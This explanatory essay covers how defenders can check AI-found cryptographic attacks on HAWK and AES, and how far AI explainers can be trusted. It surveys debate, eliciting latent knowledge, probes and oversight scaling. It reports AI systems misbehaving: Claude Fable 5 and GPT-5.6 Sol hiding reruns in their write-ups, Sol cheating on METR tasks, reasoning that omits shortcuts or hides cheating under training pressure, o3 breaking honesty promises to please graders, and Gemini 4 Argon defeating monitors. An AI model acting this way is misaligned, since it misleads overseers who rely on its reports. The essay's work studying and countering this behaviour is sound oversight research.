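The best earlier attack needed to find short vectors in 211 dimensions, and the new one needs only 129. The number of operations grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the new attack needs far fewer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives a drop from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a factor of 67 million. Ivezic (2026), in *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*, points out that this pair of figures isn't in the paper's own table, which gives 2⁶² and 2³⁸ under one way of counting and 2⁷⁴ and 2⁵² under another. The number of operations drops by a factor of at least four million on any of these counts.

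HAWK-256 was only a practice target for attackers. The designers proposed HAWK-512 for actual use. The estimated work needed to attack it falls from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still far too much to carry out.

### How people checked the HAWK attack

Anthropic released code that takes a HAWK-256 public key and produces a working signing key. According to The Hacker News, this should take about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The code then signs a message with that key, and NIST's reference program confirms that the signature is valid, so people can see that the attack works without knowing anything about lattices.

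HAWK's designers had weeks to check the attack before they withdrew HAWK, although the public saw less than a day of checking. Anthropic sent them the attack in June, and they helped to verify it before publication. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security company, an outside cryptographer wrote on NIST's mailing list about five hours after the announcement that he had confirmed the result independently. The designers withdrew HAWK the next morning, 17 hours after the announcement. They could have restored its security by doubling the size of its keys, but small keys were the main reason to use HAWK.

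Others were close to finding the attack. A draft dated 17 July describes a weaker attack on HAWK that GPT-5.6 produced by a different route, with little human guidance. Its slow step needs 193 dimensions for HAWK-256. *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (Mureau and Pellet-Mary, 2026), which a preprint archive received on 30 July, reached the same number. Van Gent told Leiden University, in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, that looking back, his own work had been missing only one modest step.

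This makes HAWK a favourable case for human checkers. The attack was unimagined rather than alien. It combined facts that specialists already knew, so they could follow the argument as soon as they saw it. People would find the argument for an alien attack much harder to follow, though they could run its code just as easily.

Running the code confirms that the attack works, but not that the explanation is right. To check the explanation, people need to test predictions that follow from it. Straznickas and Weis predict that the attack should fail against Falcon, a related scheme, and against versions of HAWK built on certain other number systems. Designers can also use those predictions to work out what to change, and defenders need lessons like these that apply to a whole class of designs.

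The attack also has an explanation for general readers, Cryptography Engineering's *Summary of the HAWK attack*. Claude wrote it, and the cryptographer Matthew Green published it with a warning that it could contain errors. The summary is clear and mostly matches the paper, but it attributes the attack to a symmetry that most versions of the puzzle lack. Lattices in general do lack it, but Straznickas and Weis expect many of the other number systems that a designer might choose to be vulnerable too. A designer who read only the summary could easily underestimate how many of these systems are vulnerable.

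### An attack too large to run

The other attack is on AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles each message in ten rounds, and cryptographers study shortened versions to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. Mythos improved the best attack on a seven-round version. The attacker needs the target to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages and must then do work equal to about 2⁹⁰ encryptions. At a trillion encryptions a second, that work would take about 40 million years.

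Nasr and Carlini describe how the attack works in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*. The attacker first builds a huge table of fingerprints, each summarising one way the middle rounds could behave. The attacker then guesses a few bytes of the key, uses them to undo the outer rounds, and looks for the resulting fingerprint in the table. A match suggests that the guess is right. Mythos designed a fingerprint that is the same for every value of one of those key bytes, so the attacker no longer has to try all 256 values of that byte.

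The idea is fairly simple, but whether the attack works depends on details. The new fingerprint relies on division, and zero has no inverse, so the designers of AES set its inverse to zero. Because of that exception, the attacker's fingerprint would fail to match the right table entry about half the time, so the attack computes a second fingerprint. A reader who understood the main idea but skipped the exception could have approved an attack that misses half the keys. Computing the fingerprint in the obvious way would also make the attack slightly slower than the 2013 attack it improves on, so the whole gain depends on a series of shortcuts.

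Mythos took about a week to find the attack. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to gain confidence in it. They weren't experts in cryptography, and specialists might have been quicker. Since they couldn't run the attack, they checked it in pieces:

- They proved that the right key always produces a matching fingerprint apart from known exceptions, and had a computer check part of the mathematics.
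- They ran the complete attack on a miniature version of AES with a 24-bit key.
- They timed the two operations that the full attack would repeat most often, and multiplied up.
- On full-size seven-round AES, they recovered 50 out of 50 planted keys, but only by skipping the two parts that are too big to run, according to *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026).

Together these checks make a serious error unlikely, but they don't show how much the improvement matters in practice. Anthropic describes the attack as 200 to 800 times faster, which is true of the computing time. But the attack still needs 2¹⁰⁵ messages, and collecting them is still the largest part of the work. When Nasr and Carlini rebalanced the attack to keep time, memory and messages all as low as possible, the largest of the three fell from 2⁹⁹ to 2⁹⁶·³, a factor of about 6.5. Both figures are correct, but a defender who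 saw only the first would think the improvement was much larger.

### From running code to expert opinion

Green discussed both results on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, and concluded that verification is now the bottleneck. In his experience, models are good at producing real results but even better at producing misleading ones that look real. He thinks attacks like the one on HAWK are easy to check because anybody can run the code. He expects the need for human checkers to slow progress on subtler results for some time.

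There are four main ways to check a claim about how an attack works. This table ranks them from strongest to weakest:

| Check | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A demonstration that runs | The attack works on this target | It may work for a different reason from the one given |
| A machine-checked proof | The conclusion follows from the stated assumptions | The theorem may not say what matters |
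| A test on a weakened target | The parts work together on a small scale | The method may fail at full size |
| Expert reading | Someone who knows the field finds no error | Experts miss errors, and run out of time |

The order is only a rough guide. It is based on how much the defenders have to take on trust, which is very little when they can watch a forged signature pass NIST's own test. But a proof, for example, can cover every possible input, which no demonstration can do.

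Tests on weakened targets are better at exposing false claims than at confirming true ones. In June 2026, a month before Anthropic's announcement, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues described a far more damaging attack on HAWK in *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (2026). The computation it needed would grow only modestly with the size of the key, but the attack depended on four assumptions that they had not yet tested. Saarinen describes building a small version with the help of two AI models, over 48 hours and perhaps a few hundred prompts, in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026).

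At size 8, the critical stage succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts. At size 16, it failed in all 51, but this is weak evidence, because even at the size 8 success rate 51 attempts would all fail about 70% of the time. Stronger evidence came from a quantity that largely determines how many attempts the attack needs. It rose about 360-fold when the size doubled, from 242 to 87,330, whereas the number of attempts should have risen only about eightfold if the claim were right. Saarinen traced the fault to the fourth assumption, and the group behind the attack later acknowledged that one of their assumptions was invalid. The versions of HAWK meant for use have sizes of 512 and 1,024, which are far too big to test, but two days of work on small examples was enough to undermine the claim about them.

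Expert review is the most familiar check, but reviewers often read less than people suppose. Saarinen notes that some conference papers now run to 80 pages, 50 of them proofs that reviewers don't have to read. Reviewers can also miss errors. Ivezic describes a case from CryptanalysisBench, a set of code-breaking tasks for AI, in which a model found an error in the published security proof of an encryption scheme called KINDI and turned the error into a working attack.

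In the mailing-list discussion of HAWK, Saarinen argued that anyone who presents an AI-assisted attack should supply a machine-checkable proof or a working demonstration on a smaller target. Defenders could demand the same from an explainer. A capable explainer can probably write a test or a proof with far less effort than people need to read its reasoning, and maintainers who already have thousands of AI-found flaws to review have little time for that reading.

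### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

A proof assistant is a program that checks a mathematical argument one step at a time and rejects it if any step doesn't follow. Lean, the most widely used one for this purpose, isn't an AI, and its result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds. It can check every line of a million-line proof written by an AI. But someone must still confirm that the theorem it checked means what people think it means.

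Saarinen reproduces the last few lines of a Lean proof from OpenAI that a certain lattice problem is "NP-hard", meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Lean checks the proof only against the definition of NP-hard that somebody typed in. A careless definition that counted every problem as NP-hard would make the theorem true but useless. Anyone who wants to rely on the result can skip the proof but has to read the definitions.

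The proof checker Lean would catch a sign error in the middle of a proof but not one in the definition of the thing the proof is about, because the proof could still be valid for the wrong definition. For example, a proof that a program never leaks its key doesn't rule out leaks through timing if its definition of "leak" ignores timing, and a hostile AI could write such a definition on purpose. Defenders can reduce the risk by writing the definitions themselves before they ask for the proof, and by testing them on an attack they already understand, since a definition that doesn't count that attack as a leak is wrong.

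A failed attempt to write a machine-checkable proof can also be informative. In August 2026, Daniel Simon published a quantum algorithm for a problem that much lattice-based cryptography depends on. Saarinen asked an AI to put the algorithm and its proof into machine-checkable form. The AI succeeded with the algorithm but not the proof, in which at least two steps looked wrong. Three other researchers then proved that the algorithm doesn't solve the problem.

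Even a complete proof may teach people very little. In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a computer check of a theorem he had proved with a colleague but wasn't sure of. In June 2021, when asked who besides the two of them now understood the proof, he guessed that the computer did, along with Johan Commelin, who had led the checking. Saarinen, who quotes this answer, expects that some of the proofs needed to defend against AI code-breakers will be too complicated for anyone to follow. Defenders could rely on such a proof, but they couldn't use it to recognise a similar weakness elsewhere.

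### Debate, for attacks with no test to run

Many explanations don't allow any of the stronger checks. Suppose a hospital's board votes to switch off a safety system after months of discussion, and an explainer concludes that a hostile AI steered the members with messages tailored to each of them. The defenders can't rerun the vote or prove the explanation mathematically. They can only ask experts to read it, and the experts may not know what to look for.

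Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having a second AI argue against the first while a person judges. In the hospital case, a debate could go like this:

1. The defenders ask whether the messages caused the vote.
2. The first AI says yes and gives three supporting claims. Three members received tailored messages, the messages changed their minds, and the motion would have failed without their votes.
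3. The second AI attacks the claim it considers weakest, that the messages changed their minds.
4. The first AI splits that claim into smaller ones, one for each member. For example, it claims that the treasurer opposed the change until her first message arrived in April.
5. The second AI chooses again. It produces an email from February in which the treasurer already supports the change.
6. The judge reads the email and decides the debate on that point alone.

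If each claim splits into three and the debate goes ten levels down, the complete argument has 59,049 claims at the bottom, but the judge checks only one. The first AI can't predict which one the second will pick, so it has a reason to make all of them true. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect players, a judge who can only check short arguments could settle a much larger class of problems this way than by listening to a single AI (PSPACE rather than NP, in the terms of complexity theory).

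Debate can work well when the AIs have information that the judge lacks. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), models debated questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, up from 60% without a debate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found a less consistent benefit when the judge could see the same material as the debaters but was less able to reason about it. Defenders facing an attack they cannot understand would have both problems, because they lack facts and would also struggle to reason about them.

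### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate works only if the second AI can find the false claim. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes arguments in which neither AI can find it. The honest AI may know that the conclusion is wrong and still be unable to say where the argument fails.

For example, a quick test shows that a very large product of two primes isn't prime, but finding its factors may be beyond any computer. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because nothing smaller divides it. It splits this into 1,000 claims, each saying that no factor lies in a particular range. It arranges the ranges so that only one contains a factor, which makes 999 of the claims true. The honest debater can tell that one claim is false but not which one, so whichever claim it challenges will almost certainly be true.

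Checking a sample of the steps doesn't help much. A judge who checks ten of the 1,000 steps at random has only a 1% chance of finding the false one. If the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one false step, finding no error in those ten steps should raise the probability that it is sound from 50% to just 50.25%. The judge would have to check 500 steps to have an even chance of finding the flaw.

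The judge could ignore the argument about the large number and run the quick test instead, but no such test exists for a persuasion campaign. A dishonest explainer could build a case against the wrong culprit from 1,000 small inferences about who read what and when. The other AI could honestly say that something was wrong but be unable to show it. An honest explainer could also produce such an argument by accident.

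Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) offered a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones as before. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each smaller claim is true and doesn't have to say which one is false. The prover then picks an estimate it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

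In the example, the estimator can give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9%. If the claims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the argument no longer establishes its conclusion. The estimator has expressed a justified doubt without finding the flaw. The prover can't do much about this, because almost every claim it could pick is true, and raising one estimate from 99.9% to 100% barely changes the overall probability.

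Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest prover can win a debate with about as much computing power as its opponent, the estimator. The most important assumption is that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the estimator's probabilities don't change the conclusion. A chain of 1,000 steps fails this requirement even if every step is true, because the estimator can lower the probability of each step by a tenth of a percent, and these reductions add up. An honest prover therefore has to find a more stable argument, such as several independent lines of evidence that would each survive a few mistakes. The result also assumes that people judge the smallest claims correctly, and that training produces AIs that debate well.

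Stability is a useful but demanding standard for an explainer. In the hospital case, the explainer could support its conclusion with the timing of the messages, the wording that members repeated, and the behaviour of members who received no messages. But the explanation of an alien attack may be a single long chain of unfamiliar facts, which could lose the debate even if it is true.

### Training AI to write checkable answers

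Developers can also train an AI to give answers that a weaker checker can follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tested this on grade-school arithmetic problems. They trained a small model to judge whether solutions were correct. They then trained a larger model to write solutions, rewarding it sometimes for correct ones that the small model accepted and sometimes for wrong ones that fooled it. Then they retrained the small model on the new solutions and repeated the process.

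The honest solutions also became easier for people to check, even though no people took part in the training. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the larger model only for being correct, its solutions became harder to follow. However, the model trained for legibility solved fewer problems than the one trained only to be correct.

The models in that experiment are now far out of date, but its finding about misleading solutions still matters. The training that made honest solutions clearer also made misleading ones more convincing, and people became worse at spotting errors in the misleading ones as training went on. Clear writing is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is true. Training for legibility helps only if the explainer is honest, and it can't reveal what an explainer deliberately leaves out.

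### Oversight as the capability gap grows

All these methods get less reliable as the AI becomes more capable relative to the people or systems checking it. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures how quickly reliability falls. In its experiments, language models of different ability played four games in which one model oversees another that may be trying to deceive it. The paper rates general ability on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players. On this scale, a gap of 400 points means that the stronger side should win about ten times for each loss.

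At that gap, the overseer succeeded this often:

| Game | Overseer's success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about spotting a liar | 13.5% |
| Finding a back door in code | 10.0% |
| A simulated war game | 9.4% |

The success rates fell further as the gap widened. Debate did best, but a checker that fails almost half the time gives little protection against an attacker who can try again. Both sides were AI models, so the figures may not apply to human judges. In the back-door game, the overseer also could not run an attack and see what happened, which is the check that worked best for HAWK.

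For defenders who rely on an explainer, the gap in ability that matters is the one between the explainer and themselves. One way to bridge a wide gap is a chain, in which people check a modestly capable AI, that AI checks a slightly stronger one, and so on up to the explainer. Engels and colleagues modelled such chains and found that adding steps sometimes helps, because it makes each gap smaller. But each step also adds a chance of failure. If each of four steps works 90% of the time and failures are independent, the chain works about 66% of the time. If one system hides the next one's faults, the chain may fail much more often.

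## Whether the explaining AI says what it knows

An explainer can work out how an attack happened and still tell the defenders something else. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies this problem through a story about a diamond kept in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery. An AI runs the machinery because the sequences of actions that stop a skilled thief are too complicated for the owners to follow. The owners can only watch through a camera. A thief gets in by a method they don't understand, takes the diamond, and makes the camera keep showing it on its pedestal.

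The AI chooses its actions by predicting what the camera will show. If it correctly predicts a picture of a diamond because the thief is going to tamper with the camera, something in its calculations must represent the tampering, and in that sense it knows about it. The owners could benefit from that knowledge without understanding the trick, since they would learn from a truthful "no" to "Is the diamond still there?" that something was wrong. An explainer also has to describe the trick, but it is hard to get a truthful answer even to the yes-or-no question.

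### Two reporters with the same score

The owners train a reporter, an extra part of the AI that reads its internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. They can train it only on cases they can judge, and they reward it for giving the answers they would give. This training could produce a direct translator, which finds what the AI has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms, or a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

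Here is how each would answer "Is the diamond still there?":

| What happens | What people conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond out in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief tapes a photograph over the lens, but it hangs crooked | No | No | No |
| A thief fakes the picture by a method nobody knows | Yes | No | Yes |

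In the first three cases people are right, so both reporters get full marks and training favours neither. They differ only in the last case, where the owners would mark the true answer as wrong. If five such cases end up in a training set of 1,000, the human simulator scores 1,000 and the direct translator scores 995, so training favours the simulator.

Defenders facing an alien attack are in the situation described in the last row of the table. If they reward an explainer for accounts that their experts accept, they may get one that is very good at predicting what experts accept. Experiments solve only part of this problem, because the human simulator can use the AI's accurate predictions of what people will observe. It can correctly forecast that a countermeasure will work and then give whatever reason people would find convincing.

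### Remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by playing a game. One side proposes a method for training the reporter, and the other tries to describe a possible case, however unlikely, in which that method would still produce a human simulator. A counterexample therefore shows that a method could fail, not that it usually would.

Some of the remedies improve the training data. For example, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the correct answer. Training on these answers would penalise a reporter that imitates the people who were fooled. But a reporter could avoid the penalty by imitating an ideal observer who checks for every trick people know. That reporter would still miss an attack that corrupts the computer's memory through a fact about transistors that no person has discovered. Security teams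 already stage attacks on their own organisations, so they could easily test an explainer this way, but they could stage only attacks that people can devise.

AI assistants could first teach people more science so that they can judge harder cases. This could fail if training a network on data produces knowledge with less compute than anything resembling science does. For example, a network might learn to predict how proteins fold with a fraction of the compute needed to build one that can explain why. People could also adopt whichever model of the world predicts best, but that model might contain nothing they recognise as a diamond or a thief.

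Other remedies penalise features that a human simulator would probably have:

| What training penalises | Why it might favour the translator | How a simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A simulator has to contain a whole model of human thinking | The AI's picture of the world may be so large that translating it is more complex still |
| Long computation | A translator can reuse what the AI has already worked out | Imitating people may be fairly quick in the training cases, while translation gets slower as the AI grows |
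| Use of the AI's later calculations | A translator can answer once the AI has worked out that the thief took the diamond | If the thief tampers first, the AI may know what people will believe before it knows whether the theft happens |
| Working with many different AIs | A translation fits only the AI it was made for | A simulator can memorise its own AI and talk nonsense when attached to any other |
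| Inconsistent answers | A simulator reports tampering only where people could see it | A simulator can learn to keep its stories consistent |

A later proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* rewards reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator could get this reward by using the AI's internal state as a source of randomness to choose among the stories that fit what people saw.

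In 2021 Christiano put the chance that some method works even in the worst case at about 50%. He and his colleagues thought the penalties on computation and inconsistency had the most left to explore. Defenders could manage with less, because they need an explainer that is honest in practice, not a method that would work on any possible AI. Researchers can measure how honest current systems are.

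### Three ways an explanation can be false

Distinguishing three failures makes the measurements easier to understand. The earlier example of an encryption key that leaked through a server's response times can illustrate them.

- In an honest error, the explainer blames a memory flaw because it believes that a memory flaw was the cause.
- In an unfaithful account, it recognises the attack from a similar incident in its training data, but writes that it deduced the cause from the server's logs. The conclusion is right and the reasons are invented.
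- In deception, it knows that timing was the cause and blames memory anyway. It could also withhold effort, by deliberately stopping its investigation before it finds the answer.

Better evidence and a more capable explainer should reduce honest errors, but greater capability makes deception harder to catch. An unfaithful account does the most harm when defenders try to generalise from it, because they will look for the wrong class of attack. The human simulator doesn't fit neatly into any of these three kinds of failure, because it gives answers that the AI's own calculations contradict but need not aim to mislead people.

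### Honest explainers with false evidence

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how easily false evidence misleads an AI that audits code. They gave language models 916 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable version and a fixed one, along with notes from an analysis tool. In some notes they falsely claimed that a missing safety check was present, and in others that an existing check was missing. The models could have refuted either claim by reading the code.

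Across 16,572 audits, notes that gave false assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it, because the model searched for the check and found it. An attacker who forges evidence would therefore do better to plant a log showing that everything was normal than one that points to the wrong culprit.

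Instructions did not reliably fix the problem. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points at first, but the gain disappeared on new code. Checking each note against the code in a separate step, then showing the auditor which notes were false, worked better. This recovered 12 points for one model and half as much for another, though the smaller gain could have been chance. An explainer probably needs the same separate check on every reassuring log or tool result, especially if another AI wrote the tool.

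Liu and Gao also cite research in which models often reached the right verdict on a flaw but supported it with fabricated or uncheckable reasoning, a problem the researchers would have missed if they had graded only the verdicts.

### What the write-up leaves out

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that shows how a report can mislead without stating anything directly false. Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one that neither had seen, and gave each model 3,000 hours of GPU time to run experiments. Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable achieved no real gain.

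Both models then repeated almost identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to make a useless method look good. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The models' reasoning showed that they understood this. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In its write-up, Fable mentioned them only in passing and only for some measures, while Sol left its reruns out entirely. Both described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

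Owen and Bye could not tell whether this was intentional cheating, real confusion or incoherent behaviour, even though they could read the models' reasoning. Defenders would often face the same uncertainty about an explainer. They could at least require it to hand over every experiment it ran, including the failures, and have someone else repeat the important ones.

Cheating can also make an AI's abilities impossible to measure reliably. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR tried to estimate how long a software task Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted Sol's cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. In its documentation for the model, OpenAI also acknowledged cases of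 fabricated research results.

An explainer could cheat in the same way when it reproduces an attack. If it were asked to recover a key from a test server's response times, it might read the key from a file on that server and claim to have worked it out from the timings. The demonstration would still appear to work. Engineers could prevent this by keeping the test key on a machine that the explainer can't read, but only if they anticipate the shortcut.

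### What the written reasoning leaves out

Fable's remark about fishing came from its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Researchers learned more from this reasoning than from the finished report, but a chain of thought may also leave out what determined the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' written reasoning omits something that influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. Only the hint differed between the two versions, so a switch to the suggested answer was good evidence that the model had used it. When models switched in this way, the researchers checked whether they acknowledged using the hint in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet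 did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

In a second experiment, a model was trained in six settings where it could earn its reward through a planted shortcut. It learned to take the shortcut in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the shortcut less than 2% of the time. These are old models, and the questions were easy enough to need little written working, so the figures may not apply to an explainer that has to carry out a long investigation.

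Training can make the omissions worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an analysis of a small training run, not part of any released model, in which the system that scored the model could see its reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the reasoning too. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

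| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with cheating in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of cheating in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of cheating that the reasoning didn't mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone monitoring only the words would have thought the model was cheating much less. In a comparable run where the scorer couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. Google's result suggests that training an explainer not to write plans to mislead defenders could remove the warning and leave the behaviour, though defenders who discover such plans will be tempted to do this.

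Some models could also hide their reasoning without any such accident. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro could control what it wrote in its reasoning better than any current model can, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark for this skill did not exist yet. Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning is readable by default. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model can often defeat a monitor when it has a motive to, but that it then performs worse on hard tasks.

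Working out an attack that people cannot understand is hard, so an explainer would probably have to do much of its thinking in writing. This would help defenders, because a false final report would contradict the written reasoning behind it. People would still need to follow that reasoning well enough to notice the contradiction, and it would be full of facts that were new to them.

### Learning to please the grader

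In a passage thezvi quotes, Argon decides against hijacking a compiler because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The decision was right, but it was based on how researchers would judge it. A model that reasons this way may behave differently once it believes nobody will find out.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models act on what they think their grader rewards. They couldn't simply tell a model what the grader wanted, because it might recognise a test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated such a statement as a trap and sided with the user. So they changed the model's beliefs through training:

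1. They generated thousands of fake memos, news articles and papers. One set describes a world in which OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other set swaps the two preferences.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each set.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor.
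4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise. The gap shows how far beliefs about the grader outweigh beliefs about the leaders.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. An earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. More training had made the model's behavior depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

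To check that the method measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open-weight model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version served. A model trained to cheat on tests also responded far more to the grader than the original did, with an average shift of 86 points compared with 33. The o3 results come from coding tasks and from versions that OpenAI never meant to release in that state, so they show what this kind of training can do to a model rather than how released models behave.

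The same o3 versions reasoned about their grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts from tests designed to reveal this behaviour, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, they took such an action without any written reasoning about the grader.

A model that learns to please the security team grading its explanations is, in practice, a human simulator. Defenders could adapt the experiment to check for this by training one copy of the explainer to believe that its graders favour blaming outside hackers, and another to believe that they favour blaming staff. Each would also learn from documents that the company wants the true cause. Both copies would then investigate the same staged attack. If they blamed different people, the defenders would know that at least one copy had followed its graders' supposed preference instead of the evidence.

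### Looking inside the explainer

Interpretability offers a way to check an explainer without relying on what it writes. A linear probe computes a score from a language model's activations, the lists of numbers inside it, to estimate whether the model represents a particular thing, such as a statement being false. Schut and colleagues scored AlphaZero's positions in much the same way.

The closest experiment to the SmartVault is *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), by Mallen, Brumley and colleagues. They trained models to answer questions wrongly whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt and correctly otherwise. Probes trained on truthful cases could often recover the right answer from the model's activations even when its output was wrong. The best method closed 89% of the gap in accuracy between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder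 than any in the probe's training. The correct answers were reliably known because the questions included simple arithmetic. But the models were small, and they were trained to give wrong answers on cue rather than to conceal anything for a purpose.

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) studied cases closer to deliberate concealment, in which a model hid insider trading from its managers or did badly on a test on purpose. The probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations. The researchers judged the probe against the model's responses, which readers could recognise as deceptive because they knew the full scenario.

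Even with a probe this good, defenders would have to sort through many false alarms if deception were rare. If one explanation in 1,000 were deceptive, then out of 100,000 explanations the probe would catch about 97 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 honest ones, so only about one alarm in eleven would be real.

Developers now use such tools on their own leading models. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt never mentioned grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, probes distinguished training settings that were easier to cheat in from harder ones. Nobody can compare these findings with a record of what the models were really thinking. Researchers checked Fable in a different way, by suppressing its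 internal representation of the grader. The model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward, which suggests that the representation was affecting what it did.

A probe answers only one question, chosen in advance. For a more flexible method, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language (*Activation Oracles*, 2025). In one test, researchers had trained the examined model to hint at a secret word without ever saying it, and the oracle had to name the word. Its answer could be checked against the word the researchers had planted. On three of four such tasks, the best oracles matched or beat every other method.

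Defenders could ask an activation oracle "What caused this attack?" and have it answer from the explainer's internal activations. The oracle is itself a reporter in Christiano and colleagues' sense. Its training answers come from cases where somebody already knows what the activations should contain, so it could learn to describe what people would expect to find there. Because the oracle is a language model, it can also make things up.

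An audit for hidden goals combines several of these tools. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known faults in the system that scored it, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to its weights and training data and found the hidden goal, while the fourth could only talk to the model and failed. This is encouraging for a company that audits its own explainer, but defenders who rent one over the internet would be in the fourth team's position.

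Researchers planted the lies, secrets and goals in most of these tests, and in every case they could say in words what the tools should find. A test for an alien attack would need an explainer that has knowledge its testers lack. Researchers could come closer to this by training an explainer using only judges who have never heard of timing attacks, then checking whether it gives timing as the cause of a leak or some other cause those judges would accept. Experts would know the right answer, so they could tell directly whether training had produced a translator or a simulator.

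### How far trust in current models rests on evidence

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives some idea of what developers can currently demonstrate. It rated as low the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the rating in February was very low.

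METR published an outside review of that rating in October 2026. According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the review questioned Anthropic's methods but affirmed that the risk was low. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed a different part of the February report, on the risks of AI that automates research, and found its conclusion inadequately supported.

METR agreed in October that the risk was low, mainly because it thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and its training of the models' values. It considered the report's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that the same methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

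That kind of reassurance doesn't apply to an explainer for alien attacks, which would have to be roughly as capable as a very dangerous attacker. A low risk of catastrophe also doesn't mean that a model's reports are accurate, since Sol and Fable misled readers about their experiments without endangering anybody. Outsiders may also be more optimistic than the facts justify. Anthropic showed METR some examples that it left out of the public version, and METR concluded from them that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

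## Whether several AI systems would mislead defenders together

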